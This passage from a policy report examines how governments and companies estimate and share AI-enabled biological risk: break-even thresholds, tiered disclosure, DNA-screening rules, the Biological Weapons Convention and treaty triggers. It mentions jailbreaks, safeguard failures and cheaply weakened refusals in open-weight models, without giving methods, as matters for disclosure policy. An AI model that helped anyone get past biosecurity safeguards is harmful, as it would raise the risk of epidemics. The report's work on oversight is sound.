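| | The model is dangerous | The model is not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict it | 0 | 2 (too early) |
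| Release it freely | 18 (too late) | 0 |

Let $p$ be the probability that the model is dangerous, $C$ the cost of acting too early and $L$ the cost of acting too late. Restricting the model is the cheaper choice on average if

$$pL > (1-p)\,C, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

With these figures, the break-even probability is 2/20, or 10%. The company should restrict the model even though it is probably harmless. If acting too late cost $198 billion, the break-even point would fall to 1%, and if the two mistakes cost the same, it would be 50%.

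The threshold also depends on who bears the costs. A company bears much of the cost of restricting its own model, but most of the cost of an epidemic falls on other people. If the company counted all of the $2 billion but only 1% of the $18 billion, it would not restrict the model until it was 92% sure that the model was dangerous. This is a strong reason not to leave the choice of threshold entirely to developers.

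When the probability is uncertain, a third option is to buy more evidence. Suppose the company thinks there is a 15% chance that the model is dangerous. Restricting it has an expected cost of $1.7 billion, and releasing it $2.7 billion. A trial would detect 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. If the company followed the result, its expected cost would be about $0.7 billion:

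$$0.15 \times 0.2 \times 18 + 0.85 \times 0.1 \times 2 = 0.71$$

The trial would therefore save about $1 billion, compared with the $1.9 million that Active Site's trial cost. The saving would fall to about $0.74 billion if the trial took six months of the two years and the company kept the model restricted meanwhile. Releasing the model during the trial would be riskier, especially if the company published the weights.

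A trial isn't worth running if no result could change the decision. If the company's initial estimate were 1%, a positive result would raise it to only about 7%, still below the break-even point. If the initial estimate were 90%, a negative result would lower it to 67%, still high enough that the company should restrict the model. Wide uncertainty justifies a trial when the plausible values lie on both sides of the break-even point and the trial can distinguish between them.

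A laboratory trial can therefore be worth its cost even though it leaves the number of would-be attackers as uncertain as before.

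## Sharing risk information between countries

A test or trial in one country can inform decisions wherever people use the same model, but only if officials elsewhere can see enough of the work to trust it. Nobody can check a risk estimate without seeing its inputs, and some of those inputs would help an attacker. Righetti, Liu and colleagues, and the Global Risk Index all withheld some details. This was sensible, but outsiders had to take the resulting numbers partly on trust.

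### Information hazards

Working instructions are the most obvious information hazard, but a true finding can be hazardous to spread even if it contains no instructions. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that leading AI developers support, also warns of attention hazards. A report on how people might misuse AI can give someone the idea, and an attacker can learn which model to try from a statement that one model answers a certain kind of question unusually freely.

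The Canadian AI Safety Institute argues in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the ministry ISED posted in July 2026, that evaluators should be as open as possible by default. In its view, they should still withhold hazardous datasets, methods for getting past safeguards and some test questions. Withholding test questions protects the test rather than the public, by keeping the questions out of training data.

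The table lists the main kinds of information, what each adds to a risk estimate, and what could go wrong. The last column is a rough judgement that draws on these two documents.

| Information | What it adds to an estimate | Main danger | Widest suitable audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods, in outline | The meaning of a score | Slight | Public |
| Aggregate scores | Evidence of capability | Pointing to a poorly protected model | Public, in most cases |
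| Full transcripts | Reasons why people or models failed | Usable instructions | Developer and vetted evaluators |
| Safeguard failures | Evidence that residual risk is higher than claimed | A working way past the safeguard | Developer first, others after a fix |
| Incidents | Evidence of real attempts | Imitation, exposed weaknesses | Authorities and affected companies; totals for the public |
| Suspicious DNA orders | Evidence of attempts, including ones spread over several suppliers | Loss of customers' privacy, clues to what screening misses | Suppliers and authorities |
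| Intelligence about intent | The number of likely attackers | Exposed sources | Governments; broad ranges for others |

The information that is easiest to share does the least to narrow risk estimates. Countries can exchange test methods and scores fairly freely, but these don't measure how many people would attempt an attack, which is one of the two largest sources of uncertainty in Righetti's model.

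*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) recommends what the British and American AI safety institutes should share with their foreign counterparts. It recommends sharing testing standards and software with everyone by default, but not model weights. It advises deciding case by case whether to share risk estimates, because a malicious actor who learned that a model would help with a particular kind of misuse would have more reason to try to gain access to the model.

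Each additional recipient also adds a chance of a leak. If each organisation holding a secret has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five organisations and about 40% with 50.

### Public summaries with restricted detail

Most proposals deal with the conflict through tiered disclosure, which gives different audiences different amounts of detail. Under the forum's 2025 guidelines, the public would normally learn the research question, the general method, the models tested, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted networks of researchers, developers and officials would also get complete threat models and detailed methods. Specific vulnerabilities would go only to those who need them to make a decision, such as the developer or a national security agency.

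Microsoft already uses tiered access to data and code from its research on AI and DNA screening. Researchers apply through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Swiss nonprofit, and give their identity, affiliation and intended use. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and the material ranges from low-risk summaries to critical software. RAND plans a similar division between public summaries and restricted assessments for its Risk Index Observatory. This vetting should stop most impostors, but it is weaker against an insider with a real job and a plausible project.

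The forum's guidelines also let developers decide how much to disclose based on a test's result. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer may publish little more than the overall risk level. This approach has some merit, because a false reassurance is dangerous and a model without the capability has few secrets worth protecting. But OpenAI and Anthropic now treat their leading models as having crossed their lower biological thresholds. The case for releasing those models depends on safeguards, and details of how safeguards fail are among the most restricted information, so the models that most need outside review are the hardest for outsiders to check.

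### What governments and companies share now

The main network of government AI institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, as UKTN reported in *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025).

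The network has carried out at least three joint tests, but there is little sign that they covered biology. In February 2025 members examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). That July they tested AI agents on problems such as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The published participant lists for both exercises name all ten members except the United States.

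In July 2026 the network's members met in Seoul and completed their first shared guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers tests scored by software but excludes trials with people, tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results, all of which matter a great deal for biological risk. The network plans to focus on AI agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

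Methods also spread through shared contractors. SecureBio (2026) had already won a contract from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation when it announced in February that it would develop biological tests for the European Commission. Its European consortium includes SaferAI, GovAI and Nemesys Insights, whose staff worked on several of the risk models and trials described earlier. Using the same people should make results easier to compare, but two governments could then make the same mistake and take their agreement as confirmation. For this reason, Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture" and thinks several institutes should check some results separately.

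Companies share risk information through their own channel, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about flaws in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities, including biological ones. By May 2026 the arrangement included Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Recipients may use the information only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. The forum's progress update of February 2026, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, mentions collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols but gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much information members have exchanged.

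All six belong to American groups. The Chinese developer of Kimi K2.5, one of the downloadable models in the ABC-Bench study, is not a member. In May, the forum said it was working to include other developers and exploring how to share information with governments.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reaches a much wider audience, but it reviews existing evidence, and its figure for how few biological AI tools have safeguards, for example, came from another study. Governments can use the report as a common starting point, but they can't use it to check an input that a company or another government has kept secret.

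### DNA suppliers and the AIxBio Global Forum

DNA suppliers have cooperated for longer than AI companies. Five of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, and it had 23 members by 2022, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). To join, suppliers had to show that they could screen orders, but they did not have to pass another test later. They also committed to common rules on keeping records and on refusing and reporting orders.

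IBBIS hosts a newer group, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC), which works out which DNA sequences should raise concern. By mid-2026 it had more than 30 member organisations, including the gene-synthesis consortium and the Frontier Model Forum, and had classified over 1.1 million sequences. Members can check their software against shared test sets, which regulators are using to develop their own checks. SBRC's *Defining Dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium* shows that the arrangement is fragile, because the group had funding only until the end of 2026 and was asking for between $162,500 and $539,800 to continue for another year. The larger amount is less than a third of what the Active Site trial cost.

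Even when suppliers share definitions, a customer can divide an order between them so that each may see only a harmless-looking part. US proposals have converged on information sharing as a way to catch this, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has piloted a standard for sending a design's history and intended use along with its sequence, described in *A Proposal for Biodesign Metadata Exchange for Use in Biosecurity*. This information would help suppliers assess unfamiliar designs, although a dishonest customer could lie about the purpose.

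Publishing more about suppliers could also help people avoid screening. IFP, a US think tank, estimates in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers need to screen orders to reduce risk meaningfully. It argues that partial coverage can work well if it is unclear which suppliers screen. At 80% coverage, someone choosing a supplier at random would have an 80% chance of being screened, but a reliable list of suppliers that don't screen would let them avoid it entirely. IBBIS publishes a *Global DNA Synthesis Map* showing where suppliers are, how they screen and which policies apply. Regulators need such information to find gaps in screening. One compromise would be to publish each country's rules and coverage but give details of individual suppliers only to officials.

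NTI also runs the AIxBio Global Forum, which first met in 2024 and has more than 25 members. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* lists people from AI companies, DNA suppliers and research institutions, including some in China, India, Jordan and Singapore. The forum publishes joint statements and regular reviews of new capabilities, including one for spring 2026.

Its newest group, which NTI runs with the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, brings together people who test AI models for biological capabilities in China, the EU, the UK and the US. Participants may discuss only public information, and the group won't test or certify models. It plans a common reporting template and an exercise in which members use the same finding to decide on safeguards and release. If their decisions differ, the exercise should show whether they interpret the evidence differently or have different thresholds. NTI's *AIxBio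 Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), the group's August programme, stresses that none of the tests it covers directly measures biological risk.

### Making results comparable and checkable

A common template would require each evaluator to report the exact system tested, the procedure, the results and their uncertainty. Suppose one institute reports that a model solved 55% of a set of tasks and another reports 70%. The template might reveal that the first ran the model at "high" reasoning effort and the second at "max". Evaluators don't always report this setting, and without it officials would conclude that one institute had made a mistake or that the two had tested different models. But NTI points out that a template can't show that two different tests measure the same ability.

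Pooling results also reduces the effect of chance. In an example from the Canadian institute, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%, so a model that gets 87 isn't clearly better. If ten institutes each asked 100 different questions of the same kind under the same conditions, and the model again scored 83%, the interval would narrow to about 81% to 85%.

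When the questions themselves are too sensitive to exchange, a trusted body could run the test:

1. The developer gives the body access to the model but doesn't see the questions.
2. The body runs the test and stores the answers securely.
3. It publishes the score, the uncertainty and the conditions, and sends any dangerous answers only to the developer.

The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both the developer's model and the evaluator's questions need to be kept secret, and that current methods protect evaluators especially poorly. Even with that protection, other countries would have to trust the body running the evaluation. That body could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its questions in advance, which reveals nothing about them but lets an auditor confirm later that nobody changed them. A second body with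 its own private questions would offer a better check, because the fingerprint doesn't show whether the questions are any good.

Pooling would help laboratory trials the most because they are expensive and usually too small. Several countries could pre-register a joint trial by agreeing on the main outcome and the analysis and publishing them before it starts. Each country could then pay for one site, and they would combine the data. With 59 people per group at each of four sites, the combined data would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in novices' success rate from 7% to 14%, compared with about 35% for a single site. If the four countries instead ran separate trials and checked only whether each result was statistically significant, there would be an 18% chance that all four would miss a real doubling.

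Even if a trial of this size cost the nearly $6 million estimated earlier, each of the four countries would pay only about $1.5 million. Under the nearest existing plan, the NTI group may outline study designs for organisations to run separately, but its members will not exchange unpublished data. A pooled trial would also have to protect its notebooks and transcripts. If its tasks were more realistic than Active Site's, these records might show an attacker which mistakes to avoid.

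### A safeguard failure that crosses borders

In a hypothetical case, an institute in country A finds a way past the biology safeguards of a model from country B. A company in country C runs its own licensed copy of that model for universities.

| Day | Who learns | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer in B | The method and full transcripts |
| 2 | The company in C and the institutes in B and C | Which versions fail and how badly, but not the method |
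| 3 | Other developers | The general type of flaw, so that they can check their own models |
| 14 | The company in C | That a corrected version is ready to install |
| 25 | The institutes in A, B and C | That the fix works on both services |
| 30 | The public | That there was a flaw, when each service fixed it and how it affected the risk estimate |
| 365 | Vetted researchers | The method, if it no longer works on models in use |

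On day 2, the company in C needs to know that the flaw is serious enough to justify blocking some biology requests until the fix arrives, but it doesn't need the method. Officials in C also need to know that any estimate of residual risk that assumes working safeguards is temporarily too low. However, a gap of 25 days would add fairly little risk if attackers needed months of help, as in the jailbreak simulation by Clymer and colleagues.

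This sequence has some precedent. The SBRC's members have coordinated their responses to several potential flaws in DNA screening software, using agreements based on cybersecurity practice. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi note in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that such flaws tend to affect several tools at once, which is a reason to warn other suppliers early. The Frontier Model Forum's guidelines allow wider disclosure of a flaw once the developer has fixed it or after a preset time, such as 12 months. A fixed date would be a mistake here if the company in C never installed the correction. If the model's weights were public, there might be no safe date, since nobody could update every copy.

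If the developer belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, it could quickly warn the other members through the forum. But that channel doesn't yet connect companies with governments, and the institutes' shared guide doesn't cover safeguard tests. Unless the developer or the institute in A chose to warn them, officials in country C might first hear of the flaw on day 30, along with everyone else.

### Obstacles

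Institutes that rely on voluntary access have to take into account companies' worries about losing trade secrets. Thurnherr warns that a company may stop cooperating if an institute passes its information on too freely, and would therefore keep pre-release results out of the international network. Sharing them afterwards is less risky for the company but too late to affect the release. As a compromise, an institute could tell its partners before release only whether the model has crossed an agreed threshold, and send the details later.

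Legal duties can also discourage openness. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting, in which a company must notify an authority after a defined event. If describing a near miss to other companies automatically triggered a duty to report it, they would describe fewer near misses. The forum represents the companies that would have to report, so it has an interest in narrow duties, but the same problem could affect any voluntary system.

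Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output or fix prices. Telling a rival about a jailbreak is fairly easy to defend, but an agreement among rivals to delay their models might look like a limit on output. The forum says its legal arrangements ensure compliance, and the list of permitted uses should help. However, those arrangements cover exchanges of information and do not extend to a joint decision to delay models.

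Governments classify much of what they know about attackers, including how many there might be. In Righetti's model, the factor by which AI multiplies the risk doesn't depend on the overall number of attempts, so countries could still agree on that factor and each apply it to its own secret baseline. But as with the DHS assessment, other governments and the public wouldn't know whether the total risk was large enough to worry about.

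Distrust between the United States and China limits what either will reveal. China isn't in the network of institutes, and NIST (2026) says that the US centre will use the network to advocate for American interests. Sharing methods that bring out a model's dangerous abilities can also help a rival or an attacker make better use of the model. NTI's new group avoids this problem by using only public information, so it could help Chinese and American evaluators agree on what a score means but couldn't pass on an urgent warning about a new flaw. The SBRC has members in China and already handles sensitive flaws, so it may be a better model for warnings. NTI also cites a poll it helped commission in which 85% of registered US voters supported working with China to reduce AI risks. That suggests cooperation is politically possible, although respondents weren't deciding what sensitive information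 to share.

Many countries can't run these tests. The Global Risk Index found biological AI tools from 76 countries, but the institutes' network covers at most 35, even counting every EU member. Free testing software and shared standards make it easier to start. UK AISI reports that France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to first identify the decision a test will inform, then begin with a quick test and go deeper only if it finds something. Smaller countries can also help larger ones. Kenya took part in the 2025 tests of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. If a safeguard fails in one language, attackers in any country can use that language to get around it.

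## International oversight based on shared assessments

Officials who trust another country's test result still need a rule about who must run the test and what action the result requires. Several treaties, laws and guidelines already call for some kind of biological risk assessment, but few call for it to include a probability.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The ban depends on purpose, so a state may keep dangerous agents in types and quantities that it can justify for peaceful uses such as vaccine research. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant may contain the same equipment, which makes a breach hard to prove. The Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons programme while it was a party to the treaty.

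Nobody has the job of assessing compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. States are supposed to send each other yearly declarations about their high-containment laboratories and biodefence work, but many don't, and no inspectors check the declarations that are sent. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged attack, but only after somebody reports one. An attempt to add inspections to the convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft protocol.

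In 2022 the treaty's members put verification back on the agenda and set up a working group. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) describes the group's progress by August. Negotiators had agreed on most of the text on compliance, but that text lists what later discussions of verification might cover and would not create inspectors. They had also settled much of a new mechanism for reviewing science, with one group to discuss developments and a smaller committee to report on them. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) adds that the mechanism would report to members every year. The main dispute was over transfers of materials and technology for peaceful purposes. Some states want easier access, while others want to keep their right to refuse.

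The treaty's support unit counted 93.5% of the draft as green (agreed) or yellow. That figure is a poor guide to the chance of success, because the group works by consensus and a single paragraph can hold up the rest. The Italian ambassador who had chaired the 2022 conference was optimistic, but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The group was meeting again on 7 December 2026, with five working days left. That day the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, pointed out that the treaty still had no permanent scientific body and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

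### The WHO framework and the EU's AI rules

The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) covers accidents, laboratory security and dual-use research. It advises governments, funders, institutions and publishers to assess risks before a project starts and to keep reviewing them. The framework is voluntary, and nobody has to send the results to WHO. Through a separate WHO process, governments can invite an outside team to score their country's health security, including biosafety and biosecurity, from 1 to 5, and the reports are normally public. But the scores measure a country's laws and capacities, so they can't show whether a particular project or AI model is dangerous.

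The EU comes closest to requiring a risk estimate. Article 55 of its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it must examine chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and estimate the probability and severity of harm, though they may express the estimate in words or bands instead of numbers. They usually also need independent evaluators.

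The European Commission's AI Office receives the full report, and the public gets a summary at most. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to restrict or withdraw a model. However, each company decides how much risk is acceptable, so two companies with identical estimates could reach opposite decisions and both comply with the code.

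### DNA orders

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced voluntary US guidance on DNA screening with a policy that penalizes violations. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and run adversarial tests on the software and the suppliers. Flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count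 against the whole institution.

The policy measures whether an order matches a known concern and whether the screening works, but not the chance that a customer means harm. The last requirements take effect in October 2027, if NIST has the money to do its part. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, relays doubts about NIST's budget and notes that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. A later administration could also revise the policy, since it isn't a law.

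Other governments have gone less far. The UK's October 2024 guidance asked suppliers to screen DNA orders but did not require them to. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed mandatory screening as part of a Biotech Act, which needs approval from the European Parliament and member states. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, requires buyers to register listed equipment and biological agents and bars individuals from owning them, but it does not specifically require screening of DNA orders.

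### Risky research

The United States also tightened its rules on laboratory research in 2026. ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), issued in July, ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defines by a list of harmful outcomes combined with significant consequences for society. A project that might meet this definition can go ahead only after an independent body has confirmed that it doesn't. The table lists the reviews that come before this step, as described by CITI Program, which trains researchers in such rules, beside their nearest equivalents elsewhere.

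| | United States | UK and EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | The researcher and institution, then one government-wide body | The laboratory, then a national regulator | The institution, using risk categories set by ministries |
| What they assess | Risks and benefits of work that could make an agent more dangerous | Danger of modified organisms to health and the environment, in four classes | Danger to health, farming, industry and the environment, in three levels |
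| Who sees the result | The funding agency | The regulator, with some details public | The authorities |
| What follows | Funding or refusal | Notification, and official consent for the highest classes in the UK | Approval or registration for medium- and high-risk work |
| Privately funded work | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

The UK and EU rules cover private laboratories, but officials designed them to prevent accidental harm, and a project that is safe to carry out can still produce knowledge that an attacker could use. The US policy addresses dangerous results more directly but covers only government-funded research. An interagency group will consider what to do about other research, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. In the same article, the American Society for Microbiology argues that the definitions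 are too broad and will weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

### What the rules miss

Most specialised biological AI tools fall outside all of these rules. The AI Act's duties apply to models that can do many kinds of task, which a model trained only on genomes can't. The US research policy sets up a group to monitor AI and computer-based biology but doesn't restrict either, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports. Steph Guerra, lead author of an August 2026 RAND report, is more worried about open tools and data from universities than about those drug companies keep private. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, she proposes tiered access to the data most prone to misuse, leaving the rest freely available for research.

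Oversight of models with downloadable weights is incomplete. The AI Act covers the largest of them, and its exemptions for open-source models don't apply to those with systemic risks. But the Commission can't withdraw copies that people already have. Under its guidelines, someone who modifies a model counts as a new provider only if the modification used, as a rule of thumb, more than a third of the original training compute. Weakening a model's refusals takes far less, so the person who does it would not usually have to assess the modified model.

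US oversight of biological research has for years had a gap around privately funded work. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) reviewed the main federal mechanisms and found that only one, the registration scheme for certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, applied regardless of who paid. Both of the 2026 policies again rely on federal funding. Congress could close the gap for DNA with the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a Senate bill that would require screening by every supplier that sells to US customers, backed by audits and adversarial tests, as described in the American Enterprise Institute's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. NTI notes that major US suppliers have endorsed a law covering the whole market because careful firms now compete with firms that skip the cost. Researchers, security experts and former White House officials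 called for compulsory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

Such a law would also reach some suppliers abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that conditions on access to the US market could spread screening around the world without a treaty. That should work for suppliers that want American customers, but it gives no incentive to a small firm that sells only at home in a country without screening rules.

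*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets 2030 targets for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and 90% to identify worrying sequences correctly in realistic tests. If 80% screened and 90% of those passed the tests, about 72% of suppliers would be likely to catch a dangerous order. Countries could measure progress towards these targets without agreeing on how many people are trying to place dangerous orders.

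### Common standards, national decisions

The least demanding form of cooperation is for countries to measure risk in the same way and decide separately what to do about it. The network of government AI institutes already works like this, and Hopkins recommends the same approach for DNA screening, with US rules aligned to international standards and built on NIST's benchmarks. Shared measurement requires agreed tests, specialists' scores for comparison, and harmless tasks that can stand in for dangerous ones. Countries also need to agree on what to measure, and Batalis found no clear, shared definition of which biological outcomes count as concerning, even within the US government.

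A company can game shared tests by training its model to do well on them or, when a high score would count against it, by making little effort to bring out the model's abilities. A government that wants to protect its industry can accept the shared score but set a very lenient threshold.

International aviation rules partly address the problem of lenient governments. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards, and a country that departs from one must notify ICAO of the difference. ICAO also audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. A similar rule for biology would let a government choose a weaker threshold but require it to disclose the choice. However, aviation has enough flights and accident records for a bad standard to eventually show up in the data, while a bad standard for biological risk might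 go unnoticed until an epidemic.

### Recognising one another's assessments

Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's assessments instead of repeating them. A developer would need only one evaluation before release, and countries without laboratories or specialists could rely on those that have them. Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed a related scheme in 2023, in which an international organisation would certify that a country regulates AI properly and members would refuse trade in AI with countries that fail. The US research policy contains a one-sided version that restricts work with institutions in countries whose oversight falls short of US standards, and the head of the funding agency decides which countries those are, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*.

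Mutual recognition of risk assessments works only if each country can check how the others reach their verdicts. Developers could also exploit it by applying to one country after another until one clears their model. Suppose ten countries recognise one another's assessments, and each has an independent 5% chance of clearing a dangerous model by mistake. A developer bound by the first verdict would get the model cleared 5% of the time, but one that could try all ten countries without disclosing earlier refusals would succeed about 40% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). A shared register of every application and refusal would remove most of that advantage, though a developer could still start with the most lenient assessor.

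Aviation shows the value and the main weakness of recognition. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, countries accept each other's certificates of airworthiness if the standards behind them meet the international minimum, so an aircraft does not need a separate inspection in each country it visits. Regulators around the world relied heavily on the US certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, although the US authority had delegated much of the work to Boeing. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and European regulators carried out their own review before letting it fly again. Recognition can therefore spread one assessor's mistake to every country that relies on the assessment. Regulators were able to ground the 737 MAX, but no one can withdraw an AI model from people who have already downloaded it.

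### An international body

The most ambitious proposal is a permanent organisation that assesses risks itself and reports to all its members. In 2020 Kazakhstan's president proposed an International Agency for Biological Safety, and in 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most powerful AI systems would eventually need oversight by something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such a body would need a legal right of access, secure facilities, and staff whom rival governments trust with dangerous information.

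The IAEA shows that countries can share an assessment without agreeing about anyone's intentions. Its inspectors check whether nuclear material is where a state says it is, rather than estimating the probability that the state will build a bomb. They use fixed amounts, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, as a guide to how much missing material would matter. Biology has no equivalent amount, because a tiny sample can grow. Before 1991, inspectors concentrated on the sites that governments had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme at others. The agency later gained wider powers in countries that accept them. Even a correct finding may not stop a weapons programme. The agency reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

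AI models would be easier to inspect than laboratories in one respect, because an inspector can rerun a test on an exact copy of a model but can't go back and observe what a fermenter made last month. A developer could still cheat by submitting one version and using another, or by never declaring its most capable model. Inspectors would need to confirm which version the developer runs and have some way to look for undeclared models.

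A body could instead assess the evidence without carrying out inspections. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews published research rather than doing its own. Its scientists use fixed terms for probability ("likely" means at least 66%), and governments approve the main summary line by line. This has given countries with opposed policies a common account of the science, but the panel doesn't set their emissions targets or check whether they meet them. Line-by-line approval also gives governments a chance to soften wording they dislike. The latest full cycle took about eight years, which is far too slow for AI, and much of the evidence on biological misuse is secret.

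The proposed BWC science mechanism would be closer to this second kind of body, and yearly reports would make it faster. Some delegates have wondered whether the work should move to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, if the talks fail. CBW Events suggests that questions about scientific advice and alleged attacks would fit there. The protocol has no clause on sharing technology, so negotiators would be spared the BWC problem of balancing a science body against a cooperation body. But they would probably lose the support of countries that joined the present talks mainly for that cooperation.

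### Agreeing on triggers without agreeing on probabilities

An if-then commitment, such as the rules RAND has proposed for biological tools, ties a response to a testable capability. Countries that disagree about the probability of an epidemic might still sign one, but how easily depends on what exactly they disagree about.

Countries may disagree about whether the capability will arrive, but those that doubt it should find it cheap to commit to responding if it does. If the response would cost $5 billion, a country that sees a 50% chance of having to pay faces an expected cost of $2.5 billion, while one that sees a 5% chance faces an expected cost of $250 million.

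Disagreement about how much the capability would raise the risk is harder to work around. Suppose two countries agree that an epidemic would cost $2 trillion and that the available safeguards would halve any risk that AI adds. Country A estimates that a first capability would add one percentage point to the annual probability of an epidemic, while country B estimates only a tenth of a point. Both think a second, more advanced capability would add ten times as much as the first.

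| | Yearly benefit of safeguards, A's view | Yearly benefit, B's view | Most that both would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First capability | $10 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Second capability | $100 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |

At the first trigger, both countries would accept DNA screening and filters costing $500 million a year, but B would reject delaying new models at a cost of $5 billion. At the second trigger, both would accept the delay. So the two countries can agree on a sequence of triggers despite a tenfold disagreement about risk, if the early responses are cheap. If they differed by a factor of 1,000, B would value the safeguards at only $10 million at the first trigger, and the two could agree on little.

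Governments seem to have found it easier to agree on a dangerous AI capability than to decide what test score would show that a model has it. At a meeting in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU recognised that an AI model could pose a severe risk if it meaningfully helped non-state actors to develop or use biological weapons. China did not sign the statement. The signatories hoped to have proposals for thresholds ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that summit's declaration contained none.

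A country can also sign a commitment because it never expects to have to honor it, then dispute the test once a model passes. Forecasters did something similar, though they had no money at stake. Respondents to one survey said estimated risk would rise if a model matched the best virologists. After a model did, a later survey showed no such rise. The lower estimate may well have been right. A treaty therefore needs a way to replace a test that turns out to reveal little about risk, but the new test should apply only to later models. Otherwise, a country whose model has just crossed a threshold could escape its commitment by disputing the test.

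Countries could also avoid a trigger by not testing. The EU's computing threshold offers a possible remedy, because it requires an assessment before anyone knows what a model can do. A treaty could presume that a model above a certain size has crossed the first trigger until a recent test shows otherwise.

Two countries that test the same model may get different results. Suppose each country's test misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and the errors are independent. If one positive result is enough to trigger the response, the two tests together will miss only 4% of dangerous models but flag 19% of harmless ones. If both results must be positive, they will flag only 1% of harmless models but miss 36% of dangerous ones. A treaty could sensibly use the first rule for cheap measures and the second for expensive ones. The errors would be less independent if both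 countries hired the same contractor to run the tests.

The "then" half of these commitments also needs work. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers had done much more to evaluate the risks of AI in biology than to develop practical ways to reduce them. Its priorities include filters for biological design tools and checks on the records behind a design before anyone synthesises the DNA. These measures suit an agreement between rivals because outsiders can check some of them. Evaluators in one country can send test requests to another country's public AI models, and the two governments could arrange test orders with each other's DNA suppliers. A promise to stop developing a model inside a company is much harder to check, so countries that distrust each other would do better to begin with filters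 and screening.
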